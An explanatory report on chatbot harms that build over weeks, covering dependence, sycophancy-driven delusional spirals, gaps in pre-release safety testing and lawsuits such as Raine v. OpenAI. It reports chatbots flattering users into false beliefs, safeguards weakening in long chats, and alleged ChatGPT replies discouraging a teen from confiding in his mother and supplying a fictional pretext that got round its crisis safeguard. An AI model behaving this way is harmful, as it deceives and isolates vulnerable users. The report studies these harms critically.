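# Harms from AI assistants that appear only over weeks or months of use

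## What slow-emerging harms are and how chatbots are tested before release

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, which their makers offer for any task. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, exist mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. But many people now routinely go to general-purpose assistants for company and personal advice too, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week.

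A slow-emerging harm is one that depends on repeated use over weeks or months and is small or absent in any one session. Most of the worry about such harms is about emotional dependence, reinforced delusions, weakened judgment and escalating role-play.

### Four harms

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot so much that being without it causes distress or that it displaces other support. In a hypothetical case, a woman who has just moved to a new city tells a chatbot about a bad day at work. It replies warmly and sensibly, and suggests that she ring a friend. Anyone grading that session would pass it. A month later, she talks to the chatbot for three hours a night, has turned down two invitations so she could stay in with it, and panics when the service goes offline for an evening. Graders might well have passed all thirty sessions.

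Delusions grow through what researchers and journalists call a delusional spiral, a series of conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief. Suppose a man asks whether it is odd that the same grey car has parked opposite his flat three times this week. The chatbot replies that it might be worth keeping a note, which is harmless enough. By the end of the month, the note is a forty-page log, the chatbot is helping him search it for patterns, and both now treat it as fact that someone is watching him.

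Weakened judgment is a loss of the ability or readiness to think a question through alone. It can come from lack of practice or from overconfidence caused by a chatbot's constant agreement. A new manager who asks a chatbot to draft one awkward email saves ten minutes. If after a month she consults it on every staffing decision before forming her own view, and takes its support in a quarrel as proof that her colleague is wrong, her judgment has weakened, though it would be hard to say exactly when.

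In escalating role-play, a shared fiction moves by small steps to sexual, violent or self-destructive material, or the user stops treating it as fiction. For example, a teenager might begin a sea adventure with a chatbot whose persona (the character it plays) is a ship's captain. On the first evening, the story is about storms and pirates. Over the following weeks, the captain becomes a confidant and then a jealous lover. Each scene goes only a little further than the last, but the story eventually contains threats that the boy would never have asked for at the start.

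### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that its developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. In an ordinary chat, the model itself stays the same from one reply to the next, and only the text it reads changes.

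A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. It holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens, or about 750,000 English words, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Someone who exchanged 5,000 words a day with it in a single chat would take about five months to fill the window.

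This matters for slow harms because the model continues whatever is in its context window. If two hundred pages of conversation have treated the man in the grey car as a spy, another reply that does so fits the text better than it would have on the first day. Dohnány and colleagues describe this as a kind of role-play, in which the chatbot's manner adapts to what the user has revealed.

A new chat begins with an empty context window, so products use stored memory to carry information over from earlier chats. The software saves notes about the user or fetches passages from older chats, then places them in the new window. Thirty separate chats can then work much like one long chat, but a tester who starts from a blank account won't see this effect.

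Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It comes at least partly from training. After a model has learned to predict text, companies commonly have people score samples of its replies, then adjust it to produce more replies like those that scored well. Dohnány and colleagues point out that the scorers, like everyone else, enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, so the model can learn to validate people's beliefs. Companies do not always catch this in time. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reported Anthropic data showing that Claude was also sycophantic in a significant share of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance.

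### What companies test before release

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for its flagship model of September 2026, is a fair example of current practice. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model OpenAI released in October, lists the same kinds of tests.

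The simplest test uses a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI collects difficult examples from real use, runs the new model on them, and reports the share of answers that comply with its policies. In these standard tests, graders score only the model's final reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two new sets in October 2025, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health, which covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI then ran both on the version of ChatGPT's default model from that August and on the version that replaced it on October 3. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental-health prompts and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional-reliance prompts. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because its existing models handled them badly, so these figures don't show how the models perform in ordinary use. They do suggest that a company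 can fix a bad pattern of replies quickly once it has a test for it, and that OpenAI released the August version before it had these two tests.

In red-teaming, specialists or, increasingly, other models try to get past a model's safeguards by misleading it, wrapping a request in role-play or asking repeatedly. OpenAI's automated attackers for Astra adjust their approach over several turns. If they are allowed ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a demanding standard for a model facing someone who wants it to fail, but the woman in the new city does not want that. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that adversarial tests assume an attacker, a clear criterion of success and an identifiable moment of failure, and that psychological risk may have none of these.

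Short dialogues with a simulated user, a script or second language model that plays the human side, come closer to testing for slow-emerging harms. OpenAI runs them for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Graders check every message from the assistant and report the share that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 0.981 for mental health, 0.961 for emotional reliance and 0.901 for self-harm. The self-harm score was a statistically significant drop from the previous model's 0.967. OpenAI released the update anyway, after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

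The published average of 0.961 means that about 4 replies in 100 broke the policy on emotional reliance. Suppose that each conversation contained ten replies. If the bad replies were spread at random, about a third of the conversations would contain at least one. If they were all bunched together, only about 4 conversations in 100 would contain any, and every reply in those conversations would be bad. The average would be the same in both cases. There is some reason to suspect bunching, because Akpinar and colleagues found that in DelusionEval, a set of personal conversations, worrying behaviours such as claims to have feelings persisted across neighbouring replies far more often than chance would produce.

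Other evaluators score the conversation or scenario as a whole. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm, against 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also separates single-turn from multi-turn results. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the largest independent effort so far, with results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Those conversations contained a little over a million messages in total, or about 20 each. A person who exchanges 20 messages a day with a chatbot exchanges about 600 in a month.

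Preference comparisons are the shortest of these tests. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, or a company shows two versions of a model to different groups of live users and compares their reactions. A rater may honestly prefer the more flattering reply, but nobody checks months later what effect the flattery had.

| Test | What happens | What graders usually score |
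|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | The model answers stored prompts or continues stored conversations | The final reply |
| Red-teaming | People or models try to defeat the safeguards | An attack, or a batch of attacks |
| Simulated dialogue | A script or second model plays the user for some turns | Each reply, or the conversation |
| Preference comparison | Raters or live users compare two versions | A reply, or a pair of replies |

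The right-hand column never lists a person over time as the unit tested. Companies have noticed part of the problem. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper of November 13, 2026, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Anthropic's remedy, more testing of how conversations develop, would change the unit from the reply to the conversation but still wouldn't follow a person over time.

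Developers can also test how a model behaves late in a conversation without waiting weeks, by starting from an existing conversation. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described test conversations that are typically very long and already contain bad behaviour from past models; the new model has to take over from that point. Anthropic similarly tests whether Claude can correct course in a real conversation that has already drifted in a worrying direction. These tests measure whether a model can recover, but they do not show whether it would have drifted there by itself. They also cannot measure whether the new reply makes the user more or less lonely, because the user in the transcript never receives it.

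The value of these tests depends on whether slow harms come from replies that are bad individually. If a careful grader would mark the individual replies in a delusional spiral as bad, tests of single replies can catch the cause, and the jump from 27.3% to 92.6% is real protection. If each reply is acceptable, better grading of replies will not find the problem. Akpinar and colleagues lean towards the second view, since a single affectionate or sycophantic reply may be benign where repeated or escalating ones are not. Each view is probably true of some cases. The replies in the woman's thirty pleasant evenings were each acceptable, while the forty-page log surely includes some that a grader would fail.

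### Slow, rare and user-specific harms

A test can miss a harm because the harm takes time to appear, is rare, or occurs only in certain users. People often treat these as the same problem, but each requires a different kind of study.

A harm can be slow to appear and still be common. If a fifth of all users became dependent on an AI assistant after six weeks, researchers could find the harm by following a modest group for two months, but they could miss it completely even if they tested a million single sessions.

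A harm is rare if it affects a small share of users, however quickly it appears. It could come from one terrible reply in a first session. Suppose a chatbot helps bring on a psychotic episode in one user in 100,000. That would be 10,000 people among a billion users, but a trial with 1,000 participants would almost certainly include none of them, and running the trial for longer would hardly help. To find such harms, researchers have to search very large numbers of conversations, collect incident reports, or start from people who came to harm and compare them with similar people who did not.

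An average can conceal user-specific harms. Suppose that 95 people in 100 gain one point on a scale of well-being from using a chatbot and the other 5 lose 19 points each. The average change is zero. A larger study of the general public would only measure that zero more precisely, unless the researchers knew which users to analyze separately or deliberately recruited people like them. Dohnány and colleagues suggest who these users might be: people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence; people with social anxiety, for whom a companion that never rejects them is especially attractive; and people who are already isolated. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Such groups can be large, so user-specific harms are not necessarily rare.

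The most serious reported cases may well be slow to develop, rare and dependent on the particular user, the combination that is hardest to catch before release. Milder dependence among ordinary users would be much easier to detect.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theoretical work requires the fewest resources. A model of how beliefs change in conversation can show whether small effects could add up, and under what conditions, but not whether they actually do. Lawsuits and clinical reports describe particular people who came to harm, and can include months of detail, such as chat logs. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many similar users were fine. A plaintiff's claims also remain allegations until a court has ruled on them.

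Companies' usage data can measure how often conversations show signs of trouble across millions of users, but not what happened to those users afterward. Surveys that follow the same people over time can show whether heavy use comes before or after loneliness. Only a randomized trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, can show with much confidence that the chatbot caused a change. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of people who volunteer and the weeks the trial lasts, and it is an average unless the researchers planned for subgroups. Experiments on judgment and skill use the same logic to test whether people think less well after relying on a chatbot. Simulating users is the only method that can test how a model behaves two hundred turns into a conversation before the public uses it, but it can't measure effects on people because none take part.

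## How small effects can build up over weeks of conversation

### The feedback loop

Most accounts of how a chatbot could gradually harm a user begin with a loop between the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies. Dohnány and colleagues, in a March 2026 paper in *Nature Mental Health*, describe it roughly like this. A user mentions a worry, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, treats it as reasonable. The reply is fluent and confident and seems to come from a well-informed outsider, so the user takes it as independent support and becomes a little surer. His next message is more definite, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with. Attachment can grow in the same way. Someone who begins to think of the chatbot as a friend will write to it as a friend and get friendlier replies.

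Dohnány and colleagues used 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each to test whether a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an office worker whose team had gone to lunch without inviting them. A second copy played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions, and a third rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other's next message, with a regression coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. No human took part, and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce the paranoia, so the experiment shows only that this mutual reinforcement can happen.

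*Folie à deux*, the phrase in the paper's title, is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to someone close to them. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the label attributes psychosis to a machine. But Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays, so the disagreement is mostly about the name.

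### Why the replies lean towards agreement

The model contributes to the loop because its earlier agreement, which stays in the context window or comes back through stored memory, makes further agreement more likely. Safeguards can also weaken. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI also said it was working to ensure that the model would still respond properly if someone disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. The post gave no figures for how often safeguards fail or after how many messages. Later simulations found GPT-4o especially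 poor in extended conversations, according to *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of health records.

One possible reason is that models behave most predictably on text that resembles their training data, as Dohnány and colleagues point out. Two hundred pages in one person's private vocabulary probably resemble very little of it. Users who dislike a chatbot's manner can also give it new instructions or start again, which they can't do with a friend. A conversation that has lasted for months may therefore be one that the user has adjusted until it suited them.

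Training models to win approval adds to this buildup. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically do this training on brief, isolated interactions, while people use the models for months. A rater who scores one evening's reply to the woman in the new city doesn't see the combined effect of a month of such replies.

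Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure. A thumbs-up is used to measure everything people want from a reply, but a system that maximises thumbs-ups gets further from the other things they want. They cite a study in which models trained to give more empathetic replies became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' mistakes. OpenAI's scores from October 2025 suggest that companies can also train models against such behaviour with some success.

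### A worked example

Suppose the man who keeps seeing a grey car starts out 1% sure that someone is watching him. He asks the chatbot about it every day, and each time the chatbot agrees that it looks suspicious.

Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how probable it would be if the belief were false.

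The man assumes that the chatbot would agree with him 72% of the time if someone were watching him and 60% of the time if nobody were, a ratio of 1.2. But this chatbot agrees with him whatever the facts are, so the true ratio is 1 and he should learn nothing from its agreement.

After one day his odds are 0.0121, a belief of 1.2%. After thirty days they are

0.0101 × 1.2³⁰ ≈ 2.4,

which is a belief of about 71%. He goes from 1% to 6% in the first ten days, to 28% in the next ten and to 71% in the last ten. His family might well suspect that something happened to him in the fourth week, although the chatbot had the same effect on his odds every day.

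The result depends heavily on the ratio:

| Likelihood ratio he gives each day's agreement | Belief after 1 day | Belief after 30 days | First day above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05% | 4% | 95 |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 15% | 49 |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 71% | 26 |
| 1.3 | 1.3% | 96% | 18 |

On the first day, a user with a ratio of 1.1 would be indistinguishable from one with a ratio of 1.3. After a month, the user with the lower ratio has an odd suspicion, while the user with the higher ratio is nearly certain.

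The example makes two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that the man counts every day's agreement as fresh evidence. Most people would give less weight to the tenth "yes" than to the first. If each agreement carried half the weight of the one before (measured by the logarithm of the ratio), his belief would never reach 1.5%. However, a chatbot rarely agrees in the same way twice. It usually adds a new argument or example, which can look like new evidence.

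Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically why that misleads people. If a chatbot chooses examples to fit what the user already thinks, and the user takes them for a fair sample, even a perfectly rational user grows more confident without getting any closer to the truth. They tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. With the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot instead supplied random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A version instructed to praise people did no worse than the unmodified one, with 11.8%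 finding the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than the flattery. The typical participant finished in under six minutes and had nothing at stake, so the experiment supports the daily step in the example but not the thirty-day total.

The second assumption is that the man always asks about being followed. If he voiced his beliefs in proportion to how likely he thought they were, he would nearly always say that the car belonged to a neighbour, and an agreeable chatbot would confirm that. Batista and Griffiths prove that in their model the average belief across many users does not change. In the example, his 1% fear grows because he brings it up every day. That seems realistic, since people tend to ask about what frightens them.

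### Spirals in rational users

It would be comforting if only careless thinkers could spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model to check. A simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing between the two claims at random in proportion to how much she believes each.
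2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. In an impartial round it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, meaning the share of rounds in which the chatbot flatters the user. The user starts out 50% sure of a false claim, and they counted a catastrophic spiral whenever she became at least 99% sure of it. Each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more replies for the false claim than for the true one.

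Users almost never became convinced of the falsehood when the chatbot was impartial. This happened significantly more often when the chatbot flattered them in just one round out of ten, and half of the users were convinced when it flattered them in every round. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the flattery rate of real models at roughly 50% to 70%. They also tried a chatbot that made up random claims without regard to the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the flattering chatbot at every level, which suggests that the feedback does harm beyond that of the false statements.

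Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still choose the facts that suited the user. The second was to make users aware that the chatbot might be flattering them. Users who knew this and tried to work out how much it flattered them spiraled far less often, but their risk was still significantly higher when it did so in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that their risk fell again. With both remedies together, the risk was still above the baseline once sycophancy reached 20%. Flattery that used only true facts did more damage to these wary users than flattery that used false ones, probably because selective truth is harder to spot.

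The starting point of 50% matters a great deal. A user who gave the false claim only a 1% chance would at first voice it about once in a hundred rounds, and the same flattery would mostly push her towards the truth. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that greater initial confidence in the truth lowers the rate of spirals, but report that the pattern between conditions stays the same. They chose plausible values for the other settings rather than measuring them. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, and the model leaves out lost sleep, long hours and withdrawal from friends. Its 100 rounds don't correspond to any length of time, and could represent one evening or three months of occasional questions.

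Chandra and colleagues also treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. That is doubtful, because an ideal reasoner takes every reply into account, while many people half-read a chatbot's replies and then forget them, which would protect them quite well. The model does show that someone who reasons well can still spiral if they have a mistaken or incomplete idea of how the chatbot selects what it says.

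### Liking and wanting

Someone can come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false. Kirk and colleagues borrow an explanation from addiction research, which separates "liking" (the pleasure an experience gives) from "wanting" (the drive to seek it again). The two usually go together, but with repeated exposure a person can want something more and more while enjoying it less. In severe cases, such as gambling, this can ruin someone's life. More commonly it just leaves less time for sleep, exercise and company, as heavy smartphone use can.

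The theory predicts that the woman in the new city will be delighted by the conversations in the first week, and that by the fourth she will find them fairly dull but feel uneasy if she misses one. A test based on how much she enjoyed each session would show falling enthusiasm, and evaluators might conclude that the product was becoming less risky. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this split between enjoyment and need in a four-week trial.

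*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026), a viewpoint article, goes further and proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. A weakness of the comparison with addiction is that excitement fades and attachment deepens in good marriages too. Kirk and colleagues accept this, but argue that the pattern becomes worrying when the growing attachment brings none of the benefits of a human relationship.

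### Losing the people who would disagree

The last mechanism involves users' relationships with other people. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many users never set out to get emotional support from a chatbot. Someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and gets an unexpectedly kind reply, which they remember the next time they are upset. The chatbot is available at 2 a.m. and won't be embarrassed or busy, so talking to friends begins to seem harder by comparison. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because each choice of confidant makes the same choice more likely next time. In a 28-day trial, participants' stated preferences moved in that direction. Shi and colleagues add that companies have reason to encourage this, since they profit from return visits, and that stored memory strengthens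 the attachment.

When an assistant takes the place of friends, the user no longer hears their doubts. Suppose the man with the grey car has dinner once a week with a sceptical friend, who tells him each time that the car probably belongs to a neighbour. If he gives each remark a likelihood ratio of one third, four dinners in thirty days lower his final belief from 71% to about 3%.

If the friend turns up only once, on day 30, the man's belief drops from 71% to 44%, but about six days of agreement from the chatbot reverse that drop. Weekly dinners slow the rise in his belief without stopping it. Seven days of agreement multiply his odds by about 3.6 and a dinner divides them by 3, so they still rise by about a fifth each week, and he first passes 50% in the fifth month rather than on day 26. If he starts skipping dinners because the chatbot is easier company, his belief goes back to rising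 at the faster rate.

In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) describe a threshold rather than a steady climb like this. In their equations, the user's own scepticism pulls a belief back while the chatbot's echoing pushes it further in whichever direction it already leans. The strength of the push is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Below a critical value, doubts settle down by themselves. Above it, the belief moves to one extreme and stays there unless outside evidence is strong enough to overcome the push. On this account, one piece of solid proof would work where a friend's mild doubts might achieve nothing. Ghosh and colleagues are also more optimistic than Chandra and colleagues about warning people, but largely because they define an informed user as one on whom flattery has almost no effect.

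A person can lose friends without feeling isolated. Nielsen and Osler suggest that someone using a chatbot can feel in touch with a shared world while their own world becomes increasingly private, because the chatbot imitates a second point of view without having one. They call this existential drift and say it can happen without delusion. The idea is hard to test, but it might explain why someone in this position would truthfully tell a researcher that they did not feel alone.

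### Whether the illness comes first

All of these mechanisms depend on the chatbot changing the user. The rival explanation is that people who are already becoming unwell use chatbots more. A man in the early stages of psychosis might sleep badly, avoid his friends and turn to a chatbot at night to discuss his suspicions. His chat log would look just like that of someone the chatbot had made delusional, even if he would have become equally ill without using one.

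Nielsen and Osler take seriously the possibility that chatbots could cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability to it, but they argue that, if so, such widespread use should already have produced many more clinical cases. This argument is good against a large effect but weak against a small one. If 25 people in every 100,000 developed psychosis in an ordinary year and chatbots added one more, the total would rise by only 4%, which a health service could easily miss.

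Patients' histories don't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. Of the 185 reports analysed in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 32.4% mentioned earlier mental illness and 5.9% earlier psychosis, but people who are just becoming ill for the first time have no history to report. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common in patients having their first episode. Chatbots may trigger psychosis in vulnerable people, or people may turn to chatbots to explain strange new experiences.

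Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that users' vulnerabilities and habits interact with chatbots' sycophancy and false information. If so, a person's early illness would lead to heavier use, which would make the illness worse.

Following people from before they became heavy users would help, since researchers could see whether symptoms or use increased first. It might not be enough, because a jump in late-night chatting could be the first visible symptom. A better test would use a change that the user's illness cannot influence, such as a sudden update that makes the chatbot more flattering, like the one OpenAI released in April 2025. If chatbots contribute to delusions, new cases should become more common among existing users after such an update and less common once the company withdraws it. The health-records study found many cases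 after the release of GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy, but its design could not show that the model caused them.

The clearest test would be to randomly assign similar people to a more or less agreeable version of the assistant, limit both groups to the same hours of use, and measure how firmly they hold everyday suspicions that fall well short of psychosis. The group with the more agreeable version should become surer of its suspicions if the feedback loop is real, but the two groups should end up alike if illness merely drives use.

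## Lawsuits over suicides and breakdowns after months of chatbot use

Researchers could not ethically run a trial to test whether months of chatbot use cause suicide or psychosis. The fullest accounts of people who died or broke down after such use come from lawsuits, because families and survivors often have the chat history, with a date and time on every message. But their lawyers choose which messages to quote, and courts have tested almost none of the claims.

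### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that Sewell began using it in April 2023 and became dependent on it. He died about ten months later, in February 2024. She also sued Google and the app's two founders. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company.

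Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service rather than a product and that users had a constitutional right to receive its output as speech. A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. In May 2025, the court let part of the case proceed, including the product-liability claims. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The judge also allowed the company to invoke its users' free-speech rights, but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In July 2025, the court refused to let the company appeal immediately.

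In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia on undisclosed terms. The ruling helped later plaintiffs, but no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his devices after he died, and Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), which their lawyers wrote, quotes from them at length. It alleges this course of events:

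| Date | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Adam uses ChatGPT for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish |
| October and November 2024 | He asks about driving rules, universities, music and martial arts |
| Late autumn 2024 | He writes about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after two bereavements |
| December 2024 | He writes that the possibility of suicide calms him |
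| January 2025 | ChatGPT starts to answer his questions about suicide methods |
| March 2025 | He spends 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and tells it about attempts on his life |
| April 11, 2025 | He dies a few hours after his last conversation |

A four-week study that enrolled Adam in September would have found him using a chatbot for homework. Even a three-month study might have ended before he first mentioned suicide.

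Only some of the quoted replies look bad individually. When Adam wrote in the autumn that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and grandmother, ChatGPT explained that numbness can protect people after a loss and offered to help him think of ways to remember them. Most graders would pass that reply. By late March, according to the Raines, ChatGPT was advising him not to confide in his mother, which any careful grader would fail. Better tests of single replies might have caught the later messages, but they probably would have missed the months in which ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to being his closest confidant.

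Adam's case also shows how a user can lose the people who would disagree. He once wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. The chatbot replied that his brother knew only the version of him that Adam let people see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend.

### The weekly counts in the Raine case

The Raines' lawyers give numbers as well as quotations, which is rare. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other problems, flagged 377 of Adam's messages, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

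The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems recorded these figures in real time, but do not explain how they obtained them. They might have run Adam's saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which is open to outside developers. If so, the figures would show what the company could have detected, but not what it knew at the time.

The lawyers also give only the starting and ending weekly rates, so it is unclear whether the trouble built up gradually or began suddenly in March. A steady rise from 2.5 to 20 flags a week over the roughly 19 weeks from the beginning of December to April 11 would produce about 210 flags, well short of 377. Either some weeks had far more than 20 flags, or many of the flags date from before December.

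It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Adam writing more. In an amended complaint, the family alleged that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "a few dozen" means 36, and December's rate of flags still held in January, the software flagged about 1% of his messages at both ends of the period. On these rough figures, his use grew sharply while the share of worrying messages barely changed, which looks more like dependence than increasingly dark conversations.

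Press reports differ on what the amended complaint says grew tenfold. Gizmodo quotes it as alleging a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language, while Time describes a tenfold increase in the fraction of conversations about self-harm. If both that fraction and the overall volume had grown tenfold, the number of such messages would have grown a hundredfold. Gizmodo's version fits the original weekly counts better.

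In the most widely reported comparison, the lawyers say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam, who mentioned it 213 times. This comparison is weaker than it looks because chatbots usually write much longer messages than their users do, and a reply that names a suicide-prevention line adds to the chatbot's total. A count of the replies that encouraged Adam would be more informative.

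Automated monitoring that scores each item separately can miss risks that would be clear to anyone who had followed the conversation. The lawyers allege that a photograph Adam uploaded on his last night scored 0% for self-harm risk, although his earlier messages made its meaning plain.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. It also argued that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which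 quotes NBC News. OpenAI also said he had tried to get around its safeguards.

The Raines' own complaint partly supports this. It quotes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In another exchange, ChatGPT gave him crisis resources, then answered his question after he said it was for a fictional character. His parents' lawyers reply that ChatGPT had suggested that excuse to him.

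A hundred referrals would be about one for every two times Adam mentioned suicide. That is substantial, but what followed the referrals matters too. The Raines allege that ChatGPT only sometimes added crisis resources when Adam asked about methods, and that it continued the conversation even when it did. Both sides are describing the same log, and reading only one side's excerpts would give a misleading picture.

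### The suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers give as both 26 and 32; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. In the other three, Jacob Irwin, 30, Hannah Madden, 32, and Allan Brooks, 48, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusional disorders.

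The two firms say their clients first used ChatGPT for things like schoolwork, recipes, work or spiritual guidance, and that it gradually became a confidant. Shi and colleagues described the same route into dependence. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

In a memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the firms ask for a single judge to manage the cases. They give ages and injuries but not how long each person had used the chatbot. They state that all seven cases, and the Raines', involve GPT-4o and deaths or injuries that arose in or after April 2025. Zane Shamblin's parents, for example, blame ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

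OpenAI also released its unusually flattering update in April 2025, which makes the timing suggestive, though Adam Raine died about two weeks before the release. The Tech Justice Law Project began preparing its first suit against OpenAI only that summer, when recent deaths would have been the easiest to find, so eight cases chosen this way cannot show that harms became more common.

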